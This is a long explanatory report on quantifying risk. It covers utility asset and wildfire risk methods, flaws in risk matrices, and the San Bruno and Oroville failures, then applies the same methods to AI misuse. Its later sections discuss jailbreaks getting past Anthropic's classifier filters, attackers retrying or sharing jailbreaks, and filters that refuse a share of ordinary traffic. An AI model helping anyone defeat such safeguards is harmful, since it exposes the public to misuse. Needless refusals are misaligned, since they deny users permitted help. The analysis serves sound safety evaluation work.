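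The Energy Networks Association's draft *DNO Common Network Asset Indices Methodology V3.0* (2026) also relaxes the limit on judging equipment by its age, and has a separate table of the higher limits. For some of the new groups, such as batteries and overhead wires on poles, companies have little information about condition, so age alone could give a score of up to 8 instead of 5.5. On the current curve, an asset that scores 8 is 5.5 times as likely to fail as a new one, compared with 2.1 times for an asset that scores 5.5. The higher limits are a reasonable response to missing data, since the lower limit would treat a very old battery as if it were middle-aged. They also mean that companies will justify some replacements mainly by the equipment's age.

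### California starts from the event

The California Public Utilities Commission requires large electricity and gas companies to follow its *Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2025). Each company keeps a register of the bad events it might cause or suffer and estimates the safety risk of each one in dollars. It uses these estimates, along with comments from regulators and the public, to select the risks it will analyse in detail.

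For each selected risk, the company draws a *bow-tie diagram*. The event is the knot in the middle. The left side lists the drivers, which make the event more likely, and the right side lists the possible consequences. A simple bow tie for wildfire could contain the following.

| Drivers | Event | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Trees touching wires, high winds, worn equipment | A power line starts a wildfire | Deaths and injuries, power cuts, burnt property |

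The company has to show which parts of the diagram each mitigation affects. Trimming trees acts on a driver, which makes a fire less likely. A better evacuation warning acts on the right side of the diagram, because it may save lives but does nothing to prevent the fire. The diagram makes it easy to see when several mitigations act on one driver and none act on another. Unlike the British method, the framework also includes causes outside the equipment, such as earthquakes and people who dig into gas pipes.

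The company then divides its assets into groups called *tranches*, whose members should have a similar risk. The CPUC recommends sorting assets into five classes by likelihood and five by consequence, which gives 25 tranches. The analysis treats all assets in a tranche as having the same likelihood and consequence. A company can use other groups, but has to explain its method in a white paper before it files.

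In an invented example, a tranche contains 50 sections of power line, each with a 0.2 percent chance per year of starting a serious fire. An average fire would kill one person, cause 200,000 customer-hours of power cuts and do $20 million of damage. The company converts deaths and power cuts into dollars with standard values from government or industry. If these are $15 million for a death and $25 for a customer-hour, an average fire costs $15 million + $5 million + $20 million = $40 million. Each section's risk is 0.2 percent of that, or $80,000 a year, so the risk for all 50 sections is $4 million a year.

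Suppose insulating the wires lowers the chance of a fire to 0.08 percent. The residual risk is then $32,000 per section and $1.6 million across the tranche, so the insulation removes $2.4 million of risk a year. The company can divide that benefit by the cost of the work to rank insulation against other mitigations. It must also report deaths and power cuts in their own units, so a reader who disagrees with valuing a death at $15 million can substitute another value.

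### Five kinds of risk

California's utilities apply to the CPUC about every four years in a *rate case*, which decides how much they may spend and charge. The framework distinguishes several kinds of risk by what has been done by a certain point. In the next invented example, a utility's application covers the power lines in its most fire-prone districts, and its other lines carry another $100 million of wildfire risk a year.

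| Term | What it measures | Example, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Risk with no controls or mitigations at all | $900 million |
| Baseline risk | Risk at the start of the new rate-case cycle, after all the work the utility expects to have done by then | $300 million |
| Planned residual risk | Risk that would remain if the utility did everything it proposes | $220 million |
| Residual risk | Risk that remains after the mitigations and controls of that cycle | $240 million |
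| Overall residual risk | All the risk of this kind on the utility's system, after its progress since its first risk filing | $340 million |

Here the residual risk is $20 million higher than planned because the CPUC approved only part of the proposed work. Overall residual risk also includes the $100 million from the lines that the application left out.

How effective the same work looks depends on the starting point. The utility can truthfully say that its safety measures have removed 73 percent of the inherent risk in these districts, but most of that reduction came from earlier work. The new budget removed only $60 million, or 20 percent of the baseline. Inherent risk is also the hardest of the five to estimate, because nobody has operated a modern power network without safety measures. The useful comparison for next year's budget is between the baseline and the planned residual risk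 of each possible portfolio.

### Can anyone measure the total?

Until 2025, the utilities did not have to report overall residual risk. The regulator's staff wanted each utility to publish a graph of it for every major risk, so the public could see how far the risk had fallen. The CPUC's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025) records the argument that followed.

The Sempra companies, which supply San Diego's electricity and much of southern California's gas, objected that the total is difficult or impossible to measure because the framework had never measured risk in absolute terms. They said the graphs would depend partly on guesses about accidents that could have happened but didn't, and might mislead people. Southern California Edison said that any reconstruction of past risk would be extremely hypothetical. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) did not mind drawing the graphs but doubted that anyone needed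 them. In its view, judging whether a utility is safe enough requires only the current risk and the target.

Groups representing consumers and industrial customers supported the staff. The Utility Reform Network pointed out that utilities ask for money to reduce risk without showing how much they have already reduced it, and that a graph would put each new request in context.

The CPUC sided with the customers. It accepted that reconstructed figures would be uncertain but decided they would still help people assess progress. Its staff had also asked for an account of risk and spending going back to 2006, but the adopted rule starts the graph at each utility's first risk filing. Utilities must break the total down into safety, reliability and financial parts, in dollars and in natural units.

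This answer does not rebut Sempra's objection, because the CPUC argued only that the totals would be useful, not that they would be accurate. Inaccurate totals can still help a utility choose between two mitigations, since it only needs to compare how much each one reduces risk. If its model overstates every risk by half, the ranking stays the same. But the same error could change its decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on the total itself. The CPUC left the question of how much risk is acceptable to a later proceeding.

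A trend falls between the two. It can be informative even if every total is too high, as long as the error stays the same, but totals from a new model can't be compared with the old ones. Suppose a utility reported a risk of $400 million in its last filing and now reports $500 million using a better model. The risk seems to have grown, but if the new model would have given $600 million for the earlier date, the risk has fallen by a sixth. The framework calls this recalculation a *backcast* and requires it in some cases, such as when a utility changes how finely it divides its work for reporting. British companies will face the same problem in 2028, when the new ageing rules take effect.

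### Average losses and worst losses

The $40 million figure is an average. Most fires that power lines start are small, but a few destroy towns. The CPUC now requires utilities to describe the consequences of an event as a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible outcome. The likelihood of the event remains a single number. Staff had wanted a distribution for that too, but The Utility Reform Network replied that it makes no sense to speak of the probability of a probability.

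One way to summarise a distribution is its *expected value*, the average of all outcomes weighted by their chances. Another is its *tail average*, the average of only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10 percent. The mitigation with the better expected value may not have the better tail average.

Suppose 90 percent of fires cost $20 million and 10 percent cost $220 million, so the average is still $40 million. The utility can afford one of two equally priced measures. Extra repair crews would cut the cost of an ordinary fire to $14 million but make no difference in a very large one. A better evacuation warning would cut the cost of a very large fire to $180 million but make no difference in an ordinary one.

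| | Expected cost of a fire | Average of the worst 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | $40 million | $220 million |
| Extra repair crews | $34.6 million | $220 million |
| Evacuation warning | $36 million | $180 million |

The repair crews are better by expected value, and the warning is better by tail average. Neither option affects the chance of a fire, so multiplying by that chance would not change either ranking. A safety lead faces the same kind of choice between a filter that stops common, minor misuse and a safeguard that matters only in a catastrophe.

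The CPUC's staff wanted utilities to report the tail average because it covers the whole tail and is stable and easy to use in optimisation. The Utility Reform Network objected that it uses only a small part of the distribution, whereas the expected value uses all of it. Both are right. The expected value includes the very large fires, but it gives a dollar lost in one the same weight as a dollar lost in a small fire. Someone who prefers the tail average judges a single loss of $220 million to be worse than eleven losses of $20 million, which is a value judgement that better data on fires would not settle.

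The framework also lets a utility express this judgement through a *risk scaling function*, which gives extra weight to large losses. If the utility counted every dollar of loss above $100 million twice, the evacuation warning would reduce the expected cost by $8 million and the repair crews by $5.4 million, reversing their order. A utility that models extreme losses and uses such a function must also show the results without it, so readers can see how much the extra weight affects them.

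California currently requires expected values but leaves tail values optional. The British method uses a single typical cost for each failure and has no equivalent of the tail average. This matters less for wooden poles than for wildfires, because the worst pole failure is not thousands of times worse than a typical one.

Tail values are also harder to estimate because the worst events are rare. For wildfires, the CPUC recommends fitting a truncated power law, a curve that treats very large losses as unlikely, but far more likely than a bell curve would, and excludes losses above a set maximum. The utility has to choose that maximum and should test several values against the fires on record. Those fires may not be enough to determine the right value, because the largest possible fire may not have happened yet.

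## How reliable infrastructure risk scores have been

British and Californian power companies calculate the risk of a pole or a stretch of line to the nearest pound or dollar, but a precise figure can still be wrong. The data may be false, the list of possible failures may omit the one that happens, or the calculation may distort good data. Two well-documented failures in California, a gas explosion and a dam emergency, had different causes.

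### What coloured matrices get wrong

Many organisations rate risks with a *risk matrix* instead of putting a money value on them. The matrix is a grid of green, yellow and red cells, with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Staff place every hazard in a cell and deal with the red ones first. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. It often gives two very different risks the same rating, and it sometimes rates a smaller risk above a larger one.

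*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example using a matrix from an American military standard. One fault leaks an ounce of fluid five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another leaks ten pounds once. The matrix gives the ten-pound leak higher priority because each small leak looks negligible by itself.

Cox also constructed a case in which the matrix does worse than chance, and *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains it. The matrix has two levels on each axis. A hazard that is high on both is a high risk, one that is low on both is a low risk, and the rest are medium. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, so more severe hazards are rarer.

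| | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.65 (high) | 0.10 (low) | 0.065 | Medium |
| Hazard B | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | 0.140 | Low |

Hazard B is more than twice as large but gets the lower rating. The same is true of every such pair with these numbers, so a manager would make better choices at random. Real hazards often show a similar pattern, because past safety work has made the most severe ones rare.

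Better design can reduce these errors but can't remove them. The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why. Hazards of equal risk lie on a curve because a high frequency can offset a low severity, but the cells of a matrix have straight edges. Cox required that every red risk exceed every green one, that no small increase turn green directly into red, and that equal risks share a colour as far as the grid allows. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow. On ordinary, evenly spaced scales, a matrix that meets these conditions rates every hazard in the lowest likelihood band green, however severe it is.

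People who still use risk matrices mostly defend them as a starting point. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased, but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them early in a project as a "coarse sift" that shows where to do more detailed analysis. Each band on an axis usually covers a tenfold range, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. The ministry also warns that analysts can make a risk look smaller by splitting one accident into two, and that experts who know the matrix may skew their estimates to avoid scrutiny from managers.

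Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, as in Cox's example, but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. They found the error Cox described only after adding hypothetical infections that followed the same trend. The low category nevertheless contained risks that differed a thousandfold. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

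That seems right for hazards that are far apart in risk. But a safety lead with two monitoring systems of similar value will probably find both in the same cell, and the matrix won't help choose between them. Screening can also hide mistakes, because if a matrix wrongly rates a hazard as low, nobody does the detailed analysis that would reveal the error.

### San Bruno: a high rank and the wrong inspection

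On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline owned by the utility PG&E burst under a residential street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and traced the rupture to a short piece of pipe from 1956 whose lengthwise seam was only partly welded. Its report, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), notes that the defect would have been visible when workers installed the pipe.

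PG&E's database listed the pipe as seamless. The company used this database to identify the threats to each section and rank the sections by likelihood and consequence of failure. ISHN, an industrial safety trade magazine, quoted the NTSB's finding that poor quality control and inaccurate records had let the badly welded section go undetected for over 50 years. In *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PG&E's president, the NTSB also wrote that the company's programme understated the threats from corrosion and from faulty design and manufacture, overstated those from digging and ground movement, and ignored seam cracks and at least one seam leak already found elsewhere on the line.

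PG&E replied in *Integrity Management* (2012), its testimony to the state regulator, that none of this had affected the outcome. The company pointed out that its formula had given the section a high priority and that staff had inspected it in the first half of the programme. It admitted that the record was wrong, but argued that the correct entry would have led to the same inspection, because the industry considered pipe with a double-welded seam, which the original plans called for, as reliable as seamless pipe.

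That inspection was for external corrosion and could not detect a bad seam. Federal rules let operators treat manufacturing defects as stable if the pressure did not exceed its highest level from the previous five years. PG&E raised the pressure on the line in 2003 and 2008 to keep that level high. The NTSB found that this let the company avoid seam inspections it might otherwise have had to make, and a federal official testified that the rule was never meant for that purpose. PG&E called the pressure increases common industry practice.

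The arithmetic had flaws too. PG&E weighted its factors by the experience of the whole industry instead of its own accidents, and the percentages in one formula appeared to add up to 120. The company explained that the extra 20 was a credit for pipes that had passed a pressure test. But if the section was already ranked near the top, better weights would not have saved it. PG&E's data included a false record and left out what the company knew about other seams, and the company had ruled out the threat that mattered when it listed scenarios. A safety lead can make the same mistake by correctly ranking a threat first and then paying for a test that cannot detect it.

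*California's Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (Battis, 2022) quotes an independent panel's finding that the regulator, the CPUC, had no staff with the skills to review a utility's risk analysis in any depth, so it could not have noticed the problem. Battis, an analyst at the CPUC, traces the state's current framework to this disaster.

### Oroville: a failure that was not on the list

Oroville Dam in northern California is the tallest in the United States. On 7 February 2017, part of the concrete chute on its main spillway broke up while carrying less water than it had safely carried in earlier years. Operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, but heavy rain filled the lake, and on 11 February water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water eroded the hillside so quickly that authorities ordered about 188,000 people to evacuate. The emergency spillway held,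 and no one in the evacuation zone died from flooding.

An independent forensic team reported in January 2018 that water had most likely entered through cracks and joints in the chute, built up pressure underneath and lifted a section of the slab. The slab was thin above its drains, and some of it rested on weathered rock that held its anchors poorly. Cracks had appeared soon after construction, and engineers came to regard them as normal and kept patching them.

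Experts had repeatedly reviewed the dam at Oroville. In a *potential failure mode analysis*, engineers list the ways a dam could fail and judge which deserve attention. These reviews did not identify the danger of this sequence. The team criticised the method's ability to deal with complex systems and the reliance on visual inspections, which could not reveal what lay under the concrete. Much of the evidence was in the original design and geological records, but the reviewers had not examined them thoroughly enough to question the belief that the chute stood on good rock.

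The list of scenarios failed because people did not use data they already had. Arithmetic played little part, since no formula can give weight to an event that nobody has entered. More reviews of the same kind would probably not have helped, because each group could start from the previous group's list. Wolters Kluwer advises companies to spend less time debating whether a likelihood is a 3 or a 4 and more time mapping possible accidents and checking the critical controls. Oroville supports this advice, although Wolters Kluwer has an interest in giving it because it sells risk-management software.

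### Why California gave up its weighted score

In 2018 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) required the large utilities to combine different kinds of harm in a *multi-attribute value function*. Each utility put deaths, power cuts and financial losses on scales from 0 to 100, multiplied each score by a weight and added the results. Safety had to have a weight of at least 40 percent, but how much priority that gave safety depended on the range of harm its scale covered.

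In an invented example, a utility gives safety a weight of 50 percent and sets the top of the scale at 100 deaths, so each death adds half a point. Financial loss has a weight of 25 percent and a maximum of $5 billion, so a loss of $100 million also adds half a point. The utility therefore implicitly values a life at $100 million. If it lowers the top of the safety scale to 50 deaths, the implied value doubles to $200 million, even though the weights stay the same.

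CPUC's *Risk Spend Efficiency Assessment* (2022), written by outside consultants, found that a utility could follow the rules strictly and still get absurd results. In one of its examples, a certainty of ten deaths has the same score as a 10 percent chance of ten deaths. This can happen when a utility uses a curved scale, which gives extra weight to large accidents, and then adds up scores from separate risks. If one death scores 1 point and ten deaths in one accident score 100, then ten separate accidents, each certain to kill one person, score 10 points in total. A single accident with a 10 percent chance of killing ten people also scores 10, although its expected number of deaths is one rather than ten.

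The consultants recommended taking the values of different harms from published research or federal agencies. In December 2022 the CPUC replaced the score with the dollar values utilities now use. Utilities still have to decide what a death or a power cut is worth, but that value is now visible. They can also compare a measure's benefit with its cost. With points, they could tell that a measure removing five points of risk per million dollars might be better than one removing three, but not whether either was worth the money.

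Even after the switch, adding up the results can mislead in the same way if a utility applies a risk scaling function to its dollar losses.

### Why wildfires need a different curve

In November 2018 a PG&E line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. A bell curve fitted to ordinary fires would treat such an event as practically impossible. Under the power law that the CPUC recommends, large losses become rarer at a much slower rate. Without a maximum loss, the formula is:

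Chance that a loss exceeds x = (m / x)^a

Here m is the smallest loss that counts and a sets how quickly large losses become rare. If m is $1 million and a is 0.5, 10 percent of fires cost more than $100 million and 1 percent cost more than $10 billion. Each hundredfold increase in loss makes a fire only ten times rarer, so the largest fires account for most of the total loss.

With a at 1 or below, the formula has no finite average unless somebody sets a maximum loss. The CPUC's truncated version sets one, but the result depends heavily on the maximum chosen. When a is 0.5, the average loss is the square root of the minimum times the maximum. Raising the maximum from $10 billion to $40 billion therefore doubles the average from $100 million to $200 million per fire, even though only about one fire in 200 costs more than $10 billion under the higher maximum.

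If one fire in 200 is that large, there is a 61 percent chance that a utility with 100 fires on record has none that large among them. The chosen maximum matters little when a utility compares two measures that reduce the number of fires, because a higher maximum raises the benefit of both in the same proportion. But it can determine whether the utility spends its next million dollars on preventing wildfires or on gas pipes.

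### Changes of method and the proposal for water

California has changed its rules several times since 2014, when the CPUC made risk assessment part of the process for setting rates. According to Battis, CPUC staff asked in 2016 for estimates of risk reduction per dollar, even imperfect ones. The common weighted score followed in 2018 and dollar values in 2022. As a result, PG&E used a different method in each of its 2017, 2020 and 2024 filings.

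Most of these changes were improvements, but together they make it hard to tell whether customers are safer, because a risk measured in dollars can't be directly compared with an earlier one measured in points. A regulator that wants to improve the methods and still compare risk over time has to make utilities use both the old and new methods in at least one filing.

Britain's water industry may soon face the same issue. *The potential role and design of asset risk metrics for water infrastructure* (2025), by the economics consultancy Reckon, proposes extending the energy networks' monetised risk metrics to pipes, pumps and treatment works. It argues that Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, knows too little about the future harm from ageing assets. Ofwat has been moving towards tying funding to the number of assets a company replaces. Tying it to the amount of risk removed would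 let companies look for cheaper ways to reduce risk.

Northumbrian Water sponsored the paper. Water companies want Ofwat to allow more spending on old assets, and a metric that showed rising risk would strengthen their case. The paper leaves open whether anyone could produce the metric. Reckon expects the hardest part to be modelling how a failure affects customers and the environment, since a burst pipe may cut off a town, or nobody if water can reach the town by another route.

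One of its proposals is for companies to report the expected frequency and severity of each kind of harm, such as supply interruptions or unsafe water, before converting anything into money. This would be useful even if the full metric proved impractical, because a regulator could compare the forecasts with what happened, which is much harder with a single total in pounds.

### How to check a score

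California sometimes requires a *backcast*, which recalculates an old risk total with a new model so that it can be compared with the new total. Both totals could still be wrong, because the new model may have the same errors as the old one. To test a model, a company has to keep its original forecasts and compare them with what happened next.

Suppose a gas company ranks 1,000 sections of pipe by risk and forecasts 40 leaks over five years. It then records 20, of which 9 are in the 100 sections ranked riskiest. A random ranking would have put about 2 there. The ranking is useful, even though the forecast total was twice the actual one. If only 2 of the leaks had been in the top 100, the ranking would have been no better than random, even if the forecast total had been exactly right.

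After San Bruno, the NTSB recommended that federal auditors compare each operator's risk model with its leaks, failures and incidents, and that PG&E rebuild its own model around its recent experience. PG&E's internal reviews had been superficial and led to no improvements. Outside consultants had also audited its programme several times between 2005 and 2010 and, according to PG&E, found that it met the regulations. A compliance audit can confirm that a company has a documented ranking without testing whether the ranking predicts failures.

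California also requires regular accountability reports. According to Battis, they compare forecast with actual spending and should also show whether utilities are delivering the promised projects and risk reductions. The reports can reveal when a utility collects money for safety work and spends it on something else. They are weaker evidence about risk, because a utility usually has to calculate the "actual" reduction using the same assumptions as the forecast.

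In the earlier example of 50 power-line sections, insulation was supposed to lower the yearly chance of a serious fire on each section from 0.2 to 0.08 percent and remove $2.4 million of risk a year in total. If the utility insulates only 40 sections, it can report that it removed $1.92 million, or 80 percent of what it promised. But that figure depends on the insulation working as well as expected. Serious fires are too rare to test this, since the 40 sections should have one about every 31 years with insulation and every 12 or 13 years without it. The utility would have to compare more frequent events, such as sparks and small fires, on insulated and bare lines in similar places. This comparison would test the effect on the number of fires but not the estimate of how much damage a large one does.

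### Whether the methods have reduced losses

The most direct evidence comes from American gas pipelines. Since 2004, federal rules have required operators to identify threats to pipelines in populated areas, rank the risks, and inspect and repair the pipes. NTSB's *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015) reviewed the results after ten years, when every pipeline covered by the rules had been inspected at least once. It concluded that the rules had kept the rate of failures from corrosion and from defective pipes or welds low, but found no evidence that the total number of incidents on these pipelines had declined.

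This result is disappointing, but it doesn't prove that the rules failed. Accidents had been rising steadily in the decade before 2003, and PBS reported that they levelled off slightly afterwards. Without the rules, they might have kept rising. The low rate of corrosion and weld failures also suggests that inspections help with the problems they look for. However, the study cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of the inspections and repairs, and operators might have achieved as much by inspecting the oldest pipes first. The NTSB recommended evaluating how well the approved risk assessment methods worked. It also wanted to stop operators from relying solely on direct assessment, the type of inspection that PG&E had used at San Bruno.

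There is even less evidence for the other methods. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. No published study appears to isolate the effect of California's framework or Britain's monetised metric on deaths, fires or power cuts. The Camp Fire came four years after California adopted its framework, but PG&E had made its first filing only a year before the fire, and the state's wildfires also depend heavily on the weather. A useful test would be fairly easy in Britain, where the power companies already sort their equipment into bands by health and could publish how many assets in each band failed the following year.

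## Estimating residual risk for AI systems

A wooden pole breaks by itself, so its monetised risk needs only a chance of failure and a cost. Many of the harms that worry AI developers also need an attacker, who has to try to misuse the model, get past its safeguards and then succeed. For each kind of attack, the counterpart of the infrastructure formula is:

Residual risk per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success × share that safeguards miss

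*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the first three factors to compare different developers' safety rules. The last factor works as it does in *Belief at Risk* (2026), a paper on AI agents in which controls that are 80 percent effective leave 20 percent of the original risk.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from small companies, and each success does $1 million of harm. Without AI, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and a model's help raises that to 5 percent. The developer's safeguards stop 90 percent of the criminals from getting that help.

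| | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with AI help | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attempts without AI help | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |
| Harm per year | $20 million | $50 million | $23 million |
| Harm added by AI | None | $30 million | $3 million |

Criminals who fail to get help from the AI go back to their old methods and still do $18 million of harm. The 10% that safeguards miss therefore applies only to the $30 million of harm that AI adds, which leaves a residual risk of $3 million. Applying it to the full $50 million would give $5 million, but would wrongly count the $18 million as prevented.

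The missed share also has to be the share of attackers who get through, not the share of requests. If a filter blocks 90 percent of harmful requests and each attacker makes 20 independent tries, 88 percent of attackers get through at least once.

### Where the numbers could come from

| Number | Possible sources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Flagged requests, banned accounts, reports of attacks | Undetected attempts are missing |
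| Chance of success | Experiments with and without AI help, simulated attacks | Real targets and attackers differ from test ones |
| Harm per success | Incident records, surveys of victims | Victims under-report, and sources disagree |
| Share that safeguards miss | Red-teaming, tests with known jailbreaks | Attackers invent new methods |

A developer can count the misuse it catches, but not the misuse it overlooks or the attackers who use another company's model. Public records are incomplete in similar ways. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide damage, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures cover different things, but a calculation based only on reported losses would greatly understate the harm.

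The best evidence on the chance of success comes from experiments that give AI help to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest such trial with novices in a physical laboratory. Access to language models did not make participants more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect, and those with access got further through the procedures. A safety lead could not simply enter "no effect" in the formula, especially since the models tested are now more than a year old.

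For cyberattacks, testers can let a model attack a simulated network. In one such test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of an attack on an imitation corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. Both models date from April 2026. With so few attempts, a result of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

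When nobody can test a whole attack, analysts estimate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps. If an attack requires five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the overall chance is 33 percent. This method understates the risk if the attacker has other ways to complete a step. Three independent routes that each work 20 percent of the time give a 49 percent chance that at least one works. Anterola and colleagues divided a biological attack into six stages and found that existing AI tests mostly cover the stages where the attacker needs information. There are no generally accepted AI tests for the later stages, which depend on hands-on skill, so the researchers declined to put a number on biological risk.

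Incident records can be used to estimate the harm per successful attack, but they rarely show how much AI contributed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. Databases of software vulnerabilities, for example, typically don't record whether AI played a part. The baseline without AI is disappearing too, because once most attackers use AI for something, nobody can observe what they would have achieved without it.

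Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. In a *Delphi study*, experts make estimates separately, see or discuss each other's reasons, and then estimate again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk, they estimated the harm over five years if current practices continue, and again if organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The difference is an estimate of how much harm those efforts would prevent worldwide, but a safety lead can't use it to work out how much risk one company's filter removes.

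### Two models of cyber misuse

The most detailed attempt to put numbers into the formula comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They broke each attack into steps and estimated how the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage would change if a model could solve specific tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks. A simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

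Human experts provided estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The full set of questions would have required each expert to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, so the team dropped some questions. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

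On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also found that panels of language models track human experts well on probabilities but diverge on counts. These differences multiply in the estimate of total risk, so the increase estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times the increase estimated by the simulated ones.

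According to the models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. They appeared to reduce it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. A safety lead who took these reductions literally might cut protection against the most capable attackers because of how a model estimated a range. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, but thinks the estimates can help set priorities.

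Anterola and colleagues went further and estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add a total of about $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. Low-skilled attackers would account for 73 percent of this, mostly through phishing, email fraud and common malware. The developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to bring the total below $1 billion, a benchmark based on California's AI safety law.

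Most of the inputs are the team's own assumptions, and the estimate ignores how AI helps defenders. Its main conclusion is more reliable than the exact figure. Even with the lowest plausible amount of existing cybercrime, $100 billion, the model would add about $14 billion in damage. With the central estimate of $500 billion, the added damage would stay under $1 billion only if AI increased existing damage by less than 0.2 percent, and the team assumed almost 14 percent. The 1.5 percent target has much weaker support, because nobody has measured how far identity checks, monitoring and other restrictions reduce exposure.

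### Frameworks that cover all risks

Both models cover only cyberattacks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader method, adapted from one used in nuclear and aerospace engineering. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to harm, and record the results in a workbook that produces a risk report card. A fixed list should make it harder to miss a scenario the way the reviewers at Oroville did. But the method places risks in bands instead of deriving exact probabilities from past failures, so, as with the risk matrix, similar risks are hard to compare.

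Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to estimate risk continuously while a system is in use. They divide it among three sources and give each one a budget:

Total risk ≈ risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from models

Suppose the risk budgets are 2, 5 and 3 units, and the current risks are 4, 3 and 2. The total risk of 9 is within the overall budget of 10, but the data risk of 4 is twice its limit. Under the framework, the data the system uses would then be restricted or changed. Someone who checked only the total would miss the problem, because the unused hardware allowance offsets the excess data risk.

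The framework infers the three risks from the system's inputs and outputs because nobody can observe them directly. Its mathematical guarantees require, among other things, accurate estimates of the chance of exceeding a budget. The simple sum has no separate term for harm that arises from a combination of sources, such as dangerous data in a model capable enough to use it. Banerjee and Raju assign such effects to one source or another and call the split a working approximation. Even with perfect estimates, a safety lead would learn that "models" carry too much risk, but not whether red-teaming or monitoring would reduce it more.

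### A safeguard with a measured effect and cost

Among mitigations, Anthropic's filters for weapons-related requests come closest to having both numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions of the filters by how often paid testers found a high-risk jailbreak, defined as one that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Compute, relative to the first | High-risk jailbreaks found | Test queries | Found per million queries |
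|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Small model first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5 |

The fall in cost is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in safety is less certain because it rests on so few jailbreaks. If the last version were no better than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, with a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the last version beats the third is even weaker, since at the third version's rate testers would have found one or none about half the time. The testers' questions and payments also changed between rounds, and experts outside the programme broke the third version completely with the help of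 automated tools. Still, a developer choosing between the last two versions only needs the cheaper one to be about as safe, and the data are consistent with that.

None of these figures measures the share of real attackers that the filter misses. Anthropic's original tests give a rough idea, since about 5 percent of the jailbreaks that had worked before still got past its first filters. But those tests used a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can keep looking for new ones.

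Attackers can also share what they find. While a jailbreak that works on almost any question is circulating, the filter may miss nearly everyone who knows about it. If a new one appears every three months and the developer takes a week to notice and block it, the filter is vulnerable for about 4 weeks a year, or 8 percent of the time. Halving the response time would halve that share without any change to the filter. The compute figures in the table therefore leave out the cost of the staff who find and block jailbreaks.

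Filters also inconvenience users. The original version refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, and the newest flags 0.05 percent.

### How AI differs from poles and pipes

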